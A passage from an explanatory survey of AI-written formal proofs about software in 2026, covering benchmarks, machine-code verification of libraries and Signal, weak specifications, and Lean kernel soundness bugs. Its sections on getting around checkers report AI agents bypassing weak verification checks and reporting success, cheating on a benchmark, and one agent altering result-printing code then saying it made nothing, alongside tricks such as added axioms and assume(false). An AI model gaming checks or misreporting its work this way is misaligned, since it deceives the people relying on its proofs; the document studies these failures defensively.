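| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini-3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained model | Gemini-3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Trained model | 59.2% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 68.8% |

Two general models working together in this search reached 54.4%. Replacing both with the trained model added 14.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the search method, which is equally useful in mathematics, and the rest came from training on programs.

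Mistral's Leanstral 1.5 is a newer model trained mainly for mathematics. Mistral says it solved 587 PutnamBench problems and found five previously unreported bugs in a search of 57 open-source projects (The Decoder, *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*). The bugs show that the model can be useful on real code, but not how often it succeeds.

The best comparison comes from Ganguly and colleagues, who ran their system, EasyProver, on both mathematics and software verification problems in 2026. EasyProver uses Claude Fable 5 without further training. An agent can delegate a lemma to another agent, which starts with an empty conversation and its own copy of the project and returns only its findings. EasyProver used more than 300 agents on the hardest proofs.

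| Benchmark | Material | Proved or disproved |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Competition mathematics | 669 of 672 |
| Conditions from Xu and colleagues | Parts of existing program proofs | 597 of 600 |
| VERINA | Small Lean programs | 189 of 189 |
| *AlgoVeri* | Textbook algorithms | 77 of 77 |
| CLEVER | Small Lean programs | 113 of 143 |
| AEGIS | Rust programs translated into Lean | 1,054 of 2,000 |

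The software results count a task as resolved if the system proved the statement or proved that it was false. Of the 600 verification conditions, EasyProver proved 588 and disproved nine. Xu and colleagues had expected all 600 to be provable, so either the translation or the removal of annotations probably went wrong for those nine. The CLEVER result is hard to interpret because so many of CLEVER's specifications contain errors.

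Software quickly caught up with mathematics on the verification conditions. Aleph reached 99.4% on PutnamBench in January 2026, and EasyProver resolved 99.5% of the conditions by October. The general model and the harness were evidently good enough for both. These results do not prove that training on mathematics caused the success with software, because models like Fable 5 also learn from large amounts of code, and Ganguly and colleagues did not test the model without the harness. Measuring transfer properly would require training two otherwise identical models, one with additional mathematical proofs and one without, and testing both on software.

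### Where the same system still fails

AEGIS, the last benchmark in the table, consists of statements about ordinary program code. Ganguly and colleagues had an agent write Rust solutions to LeetCode programming problems. The tool Aeneas translated them into Lean, and the researchers kept the 2,045 of 2,356 programs whose Rust and Lean versions passed every test and gave matching results. A second agent then wrote statements about the translated programs. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement and could not change it.

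The translation makes explicit many details that a mathematical function would not have. An addition that might overflow returns either a number or a failure, and the prover has to show that the failure cannot happen. Each loop becomes a function that passes its changing variables from one step to the next. When the Rust program changes one element of an array, the Lean version builds a new array, and the prover has to show that the length and the other elements stay the same.

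EasyProver proved 52.7% of the sampled statements. It did best on statements about edge cases (84.1%) and worst on explicit contracts (31.0%), which specify what a program requires and guarantees. Its success rate fell from 66.7% on easy LeetCode problems to 37.6% on hard ones.

These rates probably underestimate what the system could do with more time. Aleph needed about six hours for an average PutnamBench problem, and many of its proofs would not have been finished within 30 minutes. A language model wrote the 943 unresolved statements, and nobody has proved or disproved them, so some may also be false.

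But AEGIS leaves out much of what makes real software difficult. Each program is a single function that takes an input and returns a result. The pipeline cannot handle hash tables, or programs that keep data between calls. Such programs often need invariants that hold in every reachable state, like the ones that no agent in *Vero* managed to prove for the piggy bank contract.

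## Autumn 2026, proofs about compiled programs in use

The programs in AEGIS were single functions that an agent had written for the test. In October and November 2026, several teams published proofs that AI agents had written about software people already use, including 123 open-source libraries and the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. These proofs were about compiled programs, which consist of the instructions a processor runs, whereas most earlier benchmarks dealt with source code.

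### Why the teams chose machine code

A proof about source code is guaranteed to hold for the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly, and compilers have bugs. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find a previously undisclosed bug in the Rust compiler, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

Even a compiler without bugs can remove something the programmer relied on. Suppose a program overwrites a secret key with zeros after using it. Nothing in the program reads those zeros, so the compiler may delete the overwrite to save time, and the key stays in memory. A proof that the source code erases the key would still be valid. CompCert's theorem would not rule this out, because it covers only observable behaviour such as input and output. If the specification required the key to be erased, the team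 would discover the problem when they could not prove that the machine code met it.

Some programs also depend on a runtime system, which is ready-made code that handles tasks such as managing memory. *who watches the watchers* describes running a verified Lean implementation of the compression library zlib on large numbers of generated inputs. These tests found a buffer overflow, an access beyond the memory set aside for some data, in Lean's runtime. A proof about the complete compiled program would have to cover the runtime, which the proof about zlib did not.

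Working with machine code also lets a team use one model for many programming languages. To prove something about a program, a proof assistant needs an exact definition of what every construct in the program's language means. Older languages may not have one. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, which is still common. For machine code, a team needs one definition for each type of processor. It lists the registers, which are small storage cells inside the processor, and states how each instruction changes the registers and the memory. The same definition works for programs compiled from C, Rust or COBOL, and for routines written directly as machine instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that such a model can also be simpler than one for a source language, which reduces the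 trusted base further.

Proving compiled programs correct is an old idea, and the seL4 team had already extended its proof to the compiled kernel by hand. A post from the security company zkSecurity describes an approach from a 2013 paper, in which a programmer writes assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions, and proves it correct in Rocq. The post's author wanted to try the method after reading the paper about ten years ago, but writing the proofs by hand was too much work. Claude Code now writes both the assembly code and the proofs, in Lean.

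A verified compiler is the main alternative. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents moved CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks. This was much faster than Leroy's original work, but the agents had his proof to translate. With such a compiler, a team could prove something about a C program in Lean and extend the result to the compiled assembly code. However, the compiler's proof covers only code compiled from C, and many widely used libraries also contain assembly code handwritten for speed.

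Working on machine code makes the proofs much harder. According to a June 2026 presentation from Lean (2026), generating proof obligations from programs inside a proof assistant had not yet scaled in either Rocq or Lean. The presentation also introduced Kraken, a Lean model of the 64-bit x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. The project began after a hackathon in December 2025 and was meant for sequential programs that compute with common registers and memory. So a few months before the autumn results, people who build these tools still considered the size of the proofs an open problem.

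### A loop in machine code

The following C function shows where the extra work comes from. It counts the spaces at the start of an input, as a program that reads text files might do.

```
size_t skip_spaces(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  size_t i = 0;
  while (i < size && data[i] == ' ') i++;
  return i;
}
```

For a RISC-V processor, a compiler might translate it like this:

```
      li    t0, 0          # i = 0
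      li    t2, 32         # 32 is the code for a space
loop: bgeu  t0, a1, done   # leave the loop if i >= size
      add   t1, a0, t0     # address of data[i]
      lbu   t1, 0(t1)      # read the byte there
      bne   t1, t2, done   # leave if it is not a space
      addi  t0, t0, 1      # i = i + 1
      j     loop
done: mv    a0, t0         # the result is i
      ret                  # return to the caller
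```

The names `a0`, `a1`, `t0` and so on are registers. At the start, `a0` holds the address of the input and `a1` its length.

Suppose the specification is that the function never reads outside its input. The machine's state consists of the contents of the registers and memory and the position of the next instruction. Write s → s′ if one instruction takes the machine from state s to state s′, and s →* s′ if some number of instructions does. The claim is then that, for every input d and every state s,

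if start(d) →* s, then s is not a fault,

where start(d) is the state in which the function begins with input d, and a fault is a state in which the next instruction would access memory it should not. The proof needs an invariant, as it does for the loop in `Largest`, but this one describes the whole machine. Every instruction must preserve it, and it must exclude faults.

The important part of the invariant is that `t0` is at most `a1` whenever the program reaches `loop`. The loop's first instruction exits if they are equal, so when the program reads a byte, `t0` is less than `a1` and the address lies inside the input. After the program adds 1 to `t0`, `t0` is still at most `a1`.

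The rest of the invariant consists of facts that a C programmer never has to write down. Registers `a0` and `a1` must keep their values throughout the loop. The register that holds the return address must also keep its value, or the last instruction would jump to the wrong place. Nothing may overwrite the program's instructions. This is easy for ten instructions, but a library has many thousands, in functions that call each other.

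The order of the two tests in the `while` line also matters. If the programmer swapped them, the function would read one byte past the end of an input containing only spaces. It would still return the right answer, and it usually wouldn't crash, because the next byte in memory normally belongs to the same program. An ordinary test would probably miss the mistake. In the proof, the step for the `lbu` instruction would fail because `t0` might equal `a1` there, provided the specification treats every read outside the input as a fault. Under a weaker specification that excludes only crashes, the faulty version could pass.

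### Fuzz tests as specifications

In October, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a verification company, applied this kind of proof to existing C libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they used Claude to prove security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software.

OSS-Fuzz uses fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and looking for crashes. For each library, developers write one or more short functions that pass an input to the code they want to test. For `skip_spaces`, the function could be:

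```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  skip_spaces(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzing tool calls this function repeatedly with different data. However long it runs, it can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

Claude turned fuzz tests into formal specifications, as RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains. A fuzz test checks whether a function crashes on the inputs tried so far, while the specification states that it doesn't crash on any input that meets certain conditions. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. The proofs are about RISC-V machine code, and Rocq checked them.

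Using fuzz tests saved most of the work of deciding what to prove. The libraries' developers had already chosen which functions mattered and how to call them, and "does not crash" means much the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser. The resulting specification is rather weak, since a decompression library could satisfy it without decompressing anything.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 per entry point. That average is nearly four times the length of the first seL4 proof, which establishes much more about its program. OSS-Fuzz includes more than a thousand projects, so calculating a success rate from the 123 libraries would require knowing how many Claude attempted and how the teams selected them.

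According to RBC-Ukraine, the project found hundreds of hidden bugs that years of ordinary testing had missed. They include:

- a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory
- a mistake in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory
- a read outside the permitted range that happens only after a particular sequence of operations on files
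- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser
- a logical error that made it possible to get around a limit on loading files.

The image decoder shows why a proof can find bugs that fuzzing misses. Fuzzing tools mostly try small inputs because they can run more of them in the same time, and they would be very unlikely to generate a suitable 64 MB file by chance. A proof has to cover every input that the specification's conditions allow, however large. Claude also repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired versions.

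The results apply only to programs that run in a single thread (doing one thing at a time) and contain all their library code in one file, and they assume a simplified model of Linux. Leip adds that the programs used musl, a small C library, and quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or Arm processors with a different C library, glibc. The theorem therefore does not apply to the copy of libexpat on an ordinary laptop, which is a different compiled program. The bug fixes are useful more widely, since a mistake in the C source usually affects every processor.

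### Bugs that do not cause a crash

A specification based on crashes leaves out most logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow. A separate test by Anthropic, published in December, gives some idea of how much knowing the rule helps in finding such bugs. The researchers collected 21 bugs that developers had disclosed between 2016 and 2026 in four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. In half of the trials they also gave it the rule, or invariant, that the bug broke, while in the others it had to work out the rule from the code. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. A bug counted as found if any input made the old and repaired versions behave differently.

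Help Net Security gives the results for four methods:

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the invariant supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing assisted by the model | 0 | 1 |

Informal correctness proofs are arguments that no proof checker verifies. Symbolic execution runs a program on unknown values instead of particular inputs and uses a solver to determine which paths the program could take. The model found the 13 bugs while reading the code, and the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two.

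The informal proofs led the model to every bug when it had the invariant, but to fewer than half when it didn't, so its main difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do. Formal proofs need this information too, so agents given only source code would probably prove many properties but miss the ones that matter.

Newer models are better at working out the invariants for themselves. When they reviewed code without being given the invariants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this gain may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without being shown any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled between eight and ten of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024. But newer models also did better on the nine bugs that no model showed any memory of, though the sample is small. Sonnet 4.5 found none of these, Opus 4.5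 found 1 and Mythos 5.2 found 5.

### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

Google DeepMind instead chose a single library and proved much more demanding properties of it. On 10 November it announced that a system called AlphaProof Code had verified the core of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol.

The proof covers two parts of the protocol, as Libnanews' *Signal* explains. The first, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one of them is offline, because that person's phone has already uploaded the necessary information to a server. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys during a conversation.

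A simplified ratchet works as follows. Both phones hold the same chain key c. For each message they compute

(cᵢ₊₁, mᵢ) = KDF(cᵢ)

where mᵢ is the key that encrypts message i, and KDF is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phones then delete the old chain key and, after use, the message key. If someone breaks into one of the phones and steals c₅, they cannot work backwards to m₄, so earlier messages stay secret. They can, however, compute m₅ and every later key. To stop this, the phones regularly exchange fresh random values and mix them into the chain. An attacker who no longer has access to the phone does not learn these values and loses track of the keys. The Triple Ratchet adds another source of fresh secrets, one designed to withstand quantum computers.

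The properties DeepMind proved include confidentiality, authentication (each person really is communicating with the other) and the protection of messages before and after certain break-ins. The proofs depend on assumptions about the attacker and the basic cryptographic functions. AlphaProof Code did not prove that a function like KDF is hard to reverse, which nobody knows how to prove. An attacker who stays inside the phone can still read everything. For PQXDH, Libnanews notes that confidentiality should hold against a quantum computer, but mutual authentication still relies on an older cryptographic assumption.

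Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how the people and the agents divided the work:

1. The researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for different kinds of agents, such as specification writers, proof workers and agents that coordinate the others.
2. Agents wrote a Lean model of the 64-bit Arm processor, including its instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program.
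3. The researchers and the agents wrote specifications for libsignal's cryptography.
4. Agents proved in about 1.2 million lines of Lean that the protocol as specified has the security properties.
5. Agents proved in another 5.3 million lines that the compiled library does what the specification requires.
6. Agents audited the result and marked the parts that a person should check.

Steps 4 and 5 fit together like the layers of the seL4 proof. If the protocol is secure and the compiled code follows it, the compiled code is secure. Most earlier proofs about cryptographic protocols covered only the design. Step 5 has more lines than step 4, which suggests that those proofs left out a lot of work, although the two parts may not be equally dense.

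According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the agents marked about 1% of the code for human review, and experts also reviewed every specification. If that 1% refers to the 6.5 million lines of Lean, it comes to about 65,000 lines, more than seven times the length of the seL4 kernel's C code. Libnanews puts the specifications and the model of the machine, which readers have to trust, at about 26,000 lines.

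DeepMind's researchers report that they spent most of their own effort on specifications rather than proofs. They conclude in their paper that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told *Wired* he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would be setting its own exam.

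The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in Signal, as one would hope for such a closely studied library, but this result alone doesn't show whether the specifications were strict enough to catch a real bug. To test this, the researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is much stronger evidence than a failed proof attempt, which can also happen with correct code. Two bugs are still a small test, particularly since the researchers knew about them in advance.

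The work took four weeks. DeepMind says expert teams have historically needed years for such a task, but the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller portions of the code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that this sped up the analysis. DeepMind did the project for free and has not disclosed what it cost. It is publishing the specifications and the proof, so other researchers can rerun the check and look for gaps.

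The proof does not cover the whole Signal app. An app could encrypt every message correctly and still copy the text somewhere else before encrypting it.

### An earlier verification for under $500

Before DeepMind used AI to verify the Signal protocol, Chuyue Sun, a researcher at an American university, and her colleagues had built an AI tool that completed a verification project for the protocol in half a day for less than $500. A comparable task had taken three specialists five months of manual work, according to Inc. Russia.

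Three people working for five months is 15 person-months, so the tool would save a great deal of labour. The comparison is probably too favourable to the tool, though. The half day and the $500 cover one run and exclude the time Sun and her colleagues spent building the tool. Verifying a protocol a second time is also easier if the first team has already settled what to prove, and DeepMind's experience suggests that settling this can be most of the work. Sun has since joined &Truth, a start-up that sells automated verification and has raised $70 million, and the figures appeared in coverage of its product.

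DeepMind claims that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol by any method. Both claims can be true if the earlier projects covered less of the code, and Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said that previous formal verification had focused on smaller portions. The $500 is therefore not an estimate of the cost of DeepMind's proof, which was presumably far higher.

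### Programs for ordinary Linux computers

Most Linux servers and PCs have x86 processors and use the C library glibc. On 30 October the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about a complete run of a program on such a system. The run starts when Linux starts the program and ends when the program exits, and it includes using memory and reading and writing text.

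Leip explains why this is harder than the same proof for RISC-V and musl. The x86 instruction set is much more complicated, and glibc does a lot of preparation before a program's own code begins. Before reaching its own code, a plain C program with glibc on x86 tends to run about ten times as many different instructions as one with musl on RISC-V. During this preparation, glibc calls a function that compares two pieces of text. The musl version has 14 instructions and 4 branches, while the glibc version the team had to deal with has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because programmers optimised it by hand for recent processors.

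The theorem covers every run of the program and states that any run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash or get stuck earlier, during glibc's preparation, but limits what the program may do in that case, such as what text it may output. The proof also assumes that requests to Linux for memory always succeed, that nothing outside the program interferes with it, and that the processor is the exact type in the team's test machine. The last assumption is quite restrictive because glibc chooses between versions of its functions depending on the processor, so the same program may run different instructions on another computer.

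The project began in mid-September, so building the model and proving the first results took about six weeks. Zellic combined AI with expert human guidance, as DeepMind did. The model handles only single-threaded programs. Zellic intends it as a framework for further proofs, and much of the effort should not have to be repeated for the next program. So far, the result mainly shows that formal verification involving x86 and glibc is feasible.

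The most detailed record of human involvement comes from a project on xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Claude Code agents verified the compiled xv6 kernel on RISC-V. The method can handle concurrent activity, which neither Zellic's models nor those of Anthropic and Theorem can do.

The project took 102 days. People wrote 6,058 prompts to the agents, about 59 a day, and half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer. The agents ran tools 501,905 times, about 83 times per prompt, and Claude was active for 2,153 hours. The true figures are probably higher, because Claude Code deletes its records after 30 days by default and the team lost some of them. People evidently had to keep steering the agents. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem needed much less steering, but they had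 a published proof to follow.

### The projects compared

| Project | What the team proved | Program | Time and human work | Cost, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | No crashes, under stated conditions | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, on RISC-V | Existing fuzz tests provided the starting point for the specifications | – |
| AlphaProof Code | Confidentiality, authentication and protection around certain break-ins | Core of libsignal, on Arm | Four weeks; experts reviewed every specification and about 1% of the code | Undisclosed |
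| Sun and colleagues | Verification of the Signal protocol | Signal protocol | Half a day, not counting development of the tool | Under $500 |
| Zellic and V12 | Every run that reaches the main function ends as specified | One program with glibc, on x86 | About six weeks, including the x86 model | – |
| xv6 | Verification of the kernel, including concurrency | Kernel of a teaching system, on RISC-V | 102 days and at least 6,058 prompts | 2,153 hours of Claude running time |

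These results do not form a series like the DafnyBench scores, because the teams proved different things about different programs, which they chose themselves. None of the projects provides a pass rate, and the known costs are too few and too dissimilar to estimate the price of verifying a typical program, let alone all software.

The first two projects show a trade-off between the number of programs and the strength of the specifications. Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries because one general property suited them all. DeepMind's properties are specific to Signal, and experts had to review each one. If proofs keep getting cheaper, the first approach will be easy to extend to more libraries, since OSS-Fuzz already has tests for them. The second approach will benefit less, because each new program needs people who understand what it should guarantee.

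Some of the work has to be done only once. A team can reuse a model of the Arm processor for any program compiled for Arm, and lemmas about a C library for any program that contains the same compiled version of that library. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic expects this reuse and better AI models to lower the cost considerably.

Choosing machine code also creates repeated work, however, because a proof about a compiled program applies only to that exact sequence of instructions. If a developer changes one line of the source or uses a newer compiler, many instructions and addresses may change, and then the old proof no longer applies. A proof about source code would still apply after a change of compiler. The xv6 team therefore measured the effort of writing its proofs separately from the effort of adapting them after recompiling the kernel.

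## What a passed proof can leave wrong

A pass rate counts the proofs that a checker accepted, so it measures progress only if those proofs establish what they appear to establish. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* gives seven tiny Lean files that all build without an error, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another appears to prove that 1 is prime.

| File | What it does | What reveals the problem |
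|---|---|---|
| Honest file | Proves 2 + 2 = 4 | No problem |
| One-number system | Uses a number system that contains only 0, so 2, 4 and 5 all stand for 0 | Reading the statement |
| Different plus sign | Redefines + so that it adds an extra 1 | Reading the definitions |
| Faulty definition | Defines a prime without requiring it to be at least 2 | Reading the definition |
| Added axiom | Declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | Lean's list of the axioms used |
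| Unfinished proof | Uses `sorry` | The same list, and a warning |
| Kernel check off | Uses a debugging option to keep the proof from the kernel | Running a checker on the stored proof |

The files with an unusual number system, plus sign or definition also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. No checker could have rejected them, because their proofs are correct. Software verification has the same problems, and checkers can also have bugs.

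### Specifications that require too little

*LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* discusses an AI-written specification for a project that shares information about computer threats. The specification is in Alloy, a language for describing and checking designs. In simplified form, it has two parts:

- Definition: the system may import a file if the policy allows unsigned imports or the file is signed.
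- Statement to check: if the policy does not allow unsigned imports and the file is not signed, the system may not import it.

Write A for "the policy allows unsigned imports" and S for "the file is signed". The definition makes "may import" the same as A ∨ S, so the statement becomes

¬A ∧ ¬S → ¬(A ∨ S),

which is true whatever A and S are. As *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* illustrates with this project, an assertion can simply restate its own definition. The check would pass even if the real program imported every file it received. A more useful statement would be about the program's steps, for example that no sequence of requests can leave an unsigned file in its database.

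A specification can also be strict in most respects but omit one requirement. In ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). If (r, s) is valid for a message, so is (r, n − s), where n is a fixed public number. Anyone who has one valid signature can therefore make a second without the secret key, so software that uses signatures to recognise duplicates can miss them. The usual fix is to accept only the smaller of s and n − s. A program without this fix could still have a correct proof that it accepts exactly the signatures that satisfy the ECDSA equation.

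Symbolic Software (2026) lists this flaw among six vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a formal verification company. The two it considers most dangerous were in a library that some of Signal's code depends on. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen over the flaws, so this is one side's account.

The share of defective specifications in benchmarks ranges from about 3% in VERINA to half in CLEVER. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the trivial solutions in their vericoding benchmark partly to faulty translation by models and partly to incomplete specifications written by people. Such defects can raise or lower a pass rate, because a weak specification makes a task easier and a contradictory one can make it impossible.

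It is harder to measure how often models write specifications that match what people want. CLEVER compares a model's specification with a human one, so it penalises a correct answer if the human specification is wrong. Sosso and colleagues let the agents judge their own specifications.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a more detailed case from a project in which AI agents wrote all the code, specifications and proofs. One specification defined the meaning of statements in an intermediate language that Verus uses. Four of its six independent reviews found errors, one of which let a reviewer construct a false proof that the whole system accepted. The agents' own validation program had reported complete success every time.

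June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the start-up Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Philipp's experience supports this, although it is only one project. It also suggests that having someone other than the specification's author look for counterexamples could partly address the problem.

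Developers can also test a specification on outputs they already know to be right or wrong. For `Largest` without its second postcondition, they could try the array 3, 1 with the result 7. The specification would accept this, which would reveal the gap before anyone attempts a proof. In another part of Philipp's project, agents had Isabelle compute the answers to 615 small logic programs from the specification and compared them with an existing solver's answers. All of the answers matched. DeepMind's test with two old Signal bugs served a similar purpose.

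*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns of another problem with AI-written formal models. A model of a system may be correct but so awkward that proving anything about it is very difficult. This wastes effort but does not produce a false assurance.

### Rules that the code does not state

To write a good specification for an existing program, someone has to know which rules the program should obey. In Anthropic's study of 21 known logic bugs, a model attempting informal correctness proofs found all 21 when it knew the rules but only eight when it did not, three fewer than with code review. Proof attempts may be less useful without the right rule because a proof of the wrong one can succeed while the bug remains.

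Anthropic's researchers say that forming a hypothesis from the source code alone remains a challenge. But models can infer many rules. Help Net Security reports that the tests found another 316 bugs in old versions of the same projects. Developers had already fixed or knew about 189, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model confirmed these findings and removed duplicates, so the total is less certain than the results for the original 21.

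A proof cannot cover a requirement that nobody thought of. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even a verified application may behave in ways its designers did not expect once people start using it.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Mathematicians can disagree about whether a formal statement captures the intended question, even when the question is famous. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI had formulated its results completely in Lean.

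Superinteressante reports that mathematicians are debating whether the proof answers the original question. The proof has hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, and it passed when members of the community ran it through checkers they had built themselves.

Lean cannot settle this debate, because someone first has to translate the prize question from ordinary mathematical language into a formal statement. That statement must specify, for example, whether an outside force acts on the fluid, how smooth the initial flow is, and what counts as a breakdown of the equations. Changing any of these gives a different theorem, and Lean can check a proof of any version.

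Computational Complexity reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborators released three results with Lean-checked proofs but held back a fourth, about a modified form of the Navier–Stokes equations, because the checking was unfinished. Checking the fourth proof in Lean would remove doubts about it, but readers would still have to judge what the modified equations imply about the original ones.

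### Ways around the checker

The simplest way to get a false statement past Lean is to assume it:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

Lean accepts this because it lets users add axioms. The command `#print axioms wrong` lists `shortcut`, so a reviewer who permits only Lean's three standard axioms would reject the theorem. In Verus, a model can write `assume(false)`, which lets the solver assume a false statement, and any postcondition follows from it.

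*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with an automatic verifier. Where the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success. In a commentary with the same title, Vaughan (2026) reports that the software has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, and that supervising the agent cost about 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand. That saving is useful only if the remaining supervision is enough to catch attempts to bypass the checks.

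How often models cheat depends on what counts as cheating. In *AlgoVeri*, more than a quarter of Gemini-3 Flash's accepted Dafny programs failed a review for whether they used the requested algorithm, though their proofs may still have been valid.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* measures how well a system detects deliberate cheating. Philipp had 61 defects planted in the system and recorded which ones its automatic checks accepted.

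| Planted defect | Number tried | Accepted at first |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate for a solver's answer | 5 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden command that skips part of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can never fail | 7 | 7 |
| False verdict in the code that prints results | 3 | 3 |
| Mistranslation between Verus and its solver | 39 | 0 |

Fourteen defects got through, all because of weaknesses in the tools surrounding the proof checkers. After repairs, the system caught every defect in the table. But the repairs were designed for these particular attacks, so new attacks might still succeed.

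The code that prints the result was an important weak point. In one test of an early version, swapping two commands made the program print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. Verus still accepted the program because the specification did not cover the printed message. The agents then extended the specification so that the program could print "verified" only if its proof check had succeeded.

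Philipp originally wanted agents to invent their own attacks, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one agent changed the code that prints the result, then reported at the end that it had created nothing. This agent had instructions to deceive, so the episode is not evidence of how often agents deceive unprompted. It does show why developers should inspect the files and not rely on an agent's report.

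The main defences are to keep specifications where the agent cannot change them, list every axiom and skipped proof, and have someone else rerun the checks from a clean copy. Philipp's system lists everything still unproved and automatically compares that list with the code. In Lean, a comparator checks that the theorem is the one requested and that its proof uses only permitted axioms.

### The Lean kernel bugs of summer 2026

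These defences still assume that the checker works. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry` and Lean accepted it, but it relied on a bug in the kernel.

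skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes Leonardo de Moura's explanation. Users of Lean can define data types with parameters, including "phantom" parameters that none of the type's data mentions. When one data type contained another in a particular way, the kernel generated an auxiliary type that left out the phantom parameters. It therefore never checked what the user had supplied for them. An invalid expression there made it possible to prove False, a statement that is never true. Since anything follows from False, the same method could have "proved" any program correct.

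Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because another part of Lean catches the invalid expression. The proof had to send its definitions directly to the kernel. Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported a smaller example on 28 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could also defeat the comparator.

Kumar's disproof also passed a version of nanoda that was a week out of date. That version did inspect the expression that the kernel had ignored, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression. nanoda's developer had fixed that bug before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

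This was one of several kernel bugs that people found with AI that summer. The week before, Patrick Hulin had found another with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It was less serious because, as Lean (2026) explains, it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel and did not affect the comparator. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False.

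One kernel bug was in how earlier results were stored. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts different expressions as equal, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that had passed. If a and b had passed, and then b and c, it treated a and c as equal too, even if a direct test would have failed. The result therefore depended on the order of the comparisons. A specially built input used this to create a definition whose parts disagreed, and then proved False from it. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has tested.

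The release notes from Lean (2026) and de Moura's explanation give these results for two alternative checkers:

| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda, written in Rust | lean4lean, written in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Did not have this bug, but an old version accepted the disproof because of another | Had the same bug |
| Results that depended on the order of comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
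| Faulty test for whether something is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the bug |
| Memory error when a counter overflowed | Not affected | Not reported |

A second checker clearly helps, but its independence matters more than the number of checkers. lean4lean had the phantom-parameter bug because its developers had copied the official kernel's method for that part. Lean now hosts a public collection of independent kernels, which anyone can add to, so that disagreements between kernels can expose bugs.

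Many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, have had bugs of this kind, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes in response to the false Collatz disproof.

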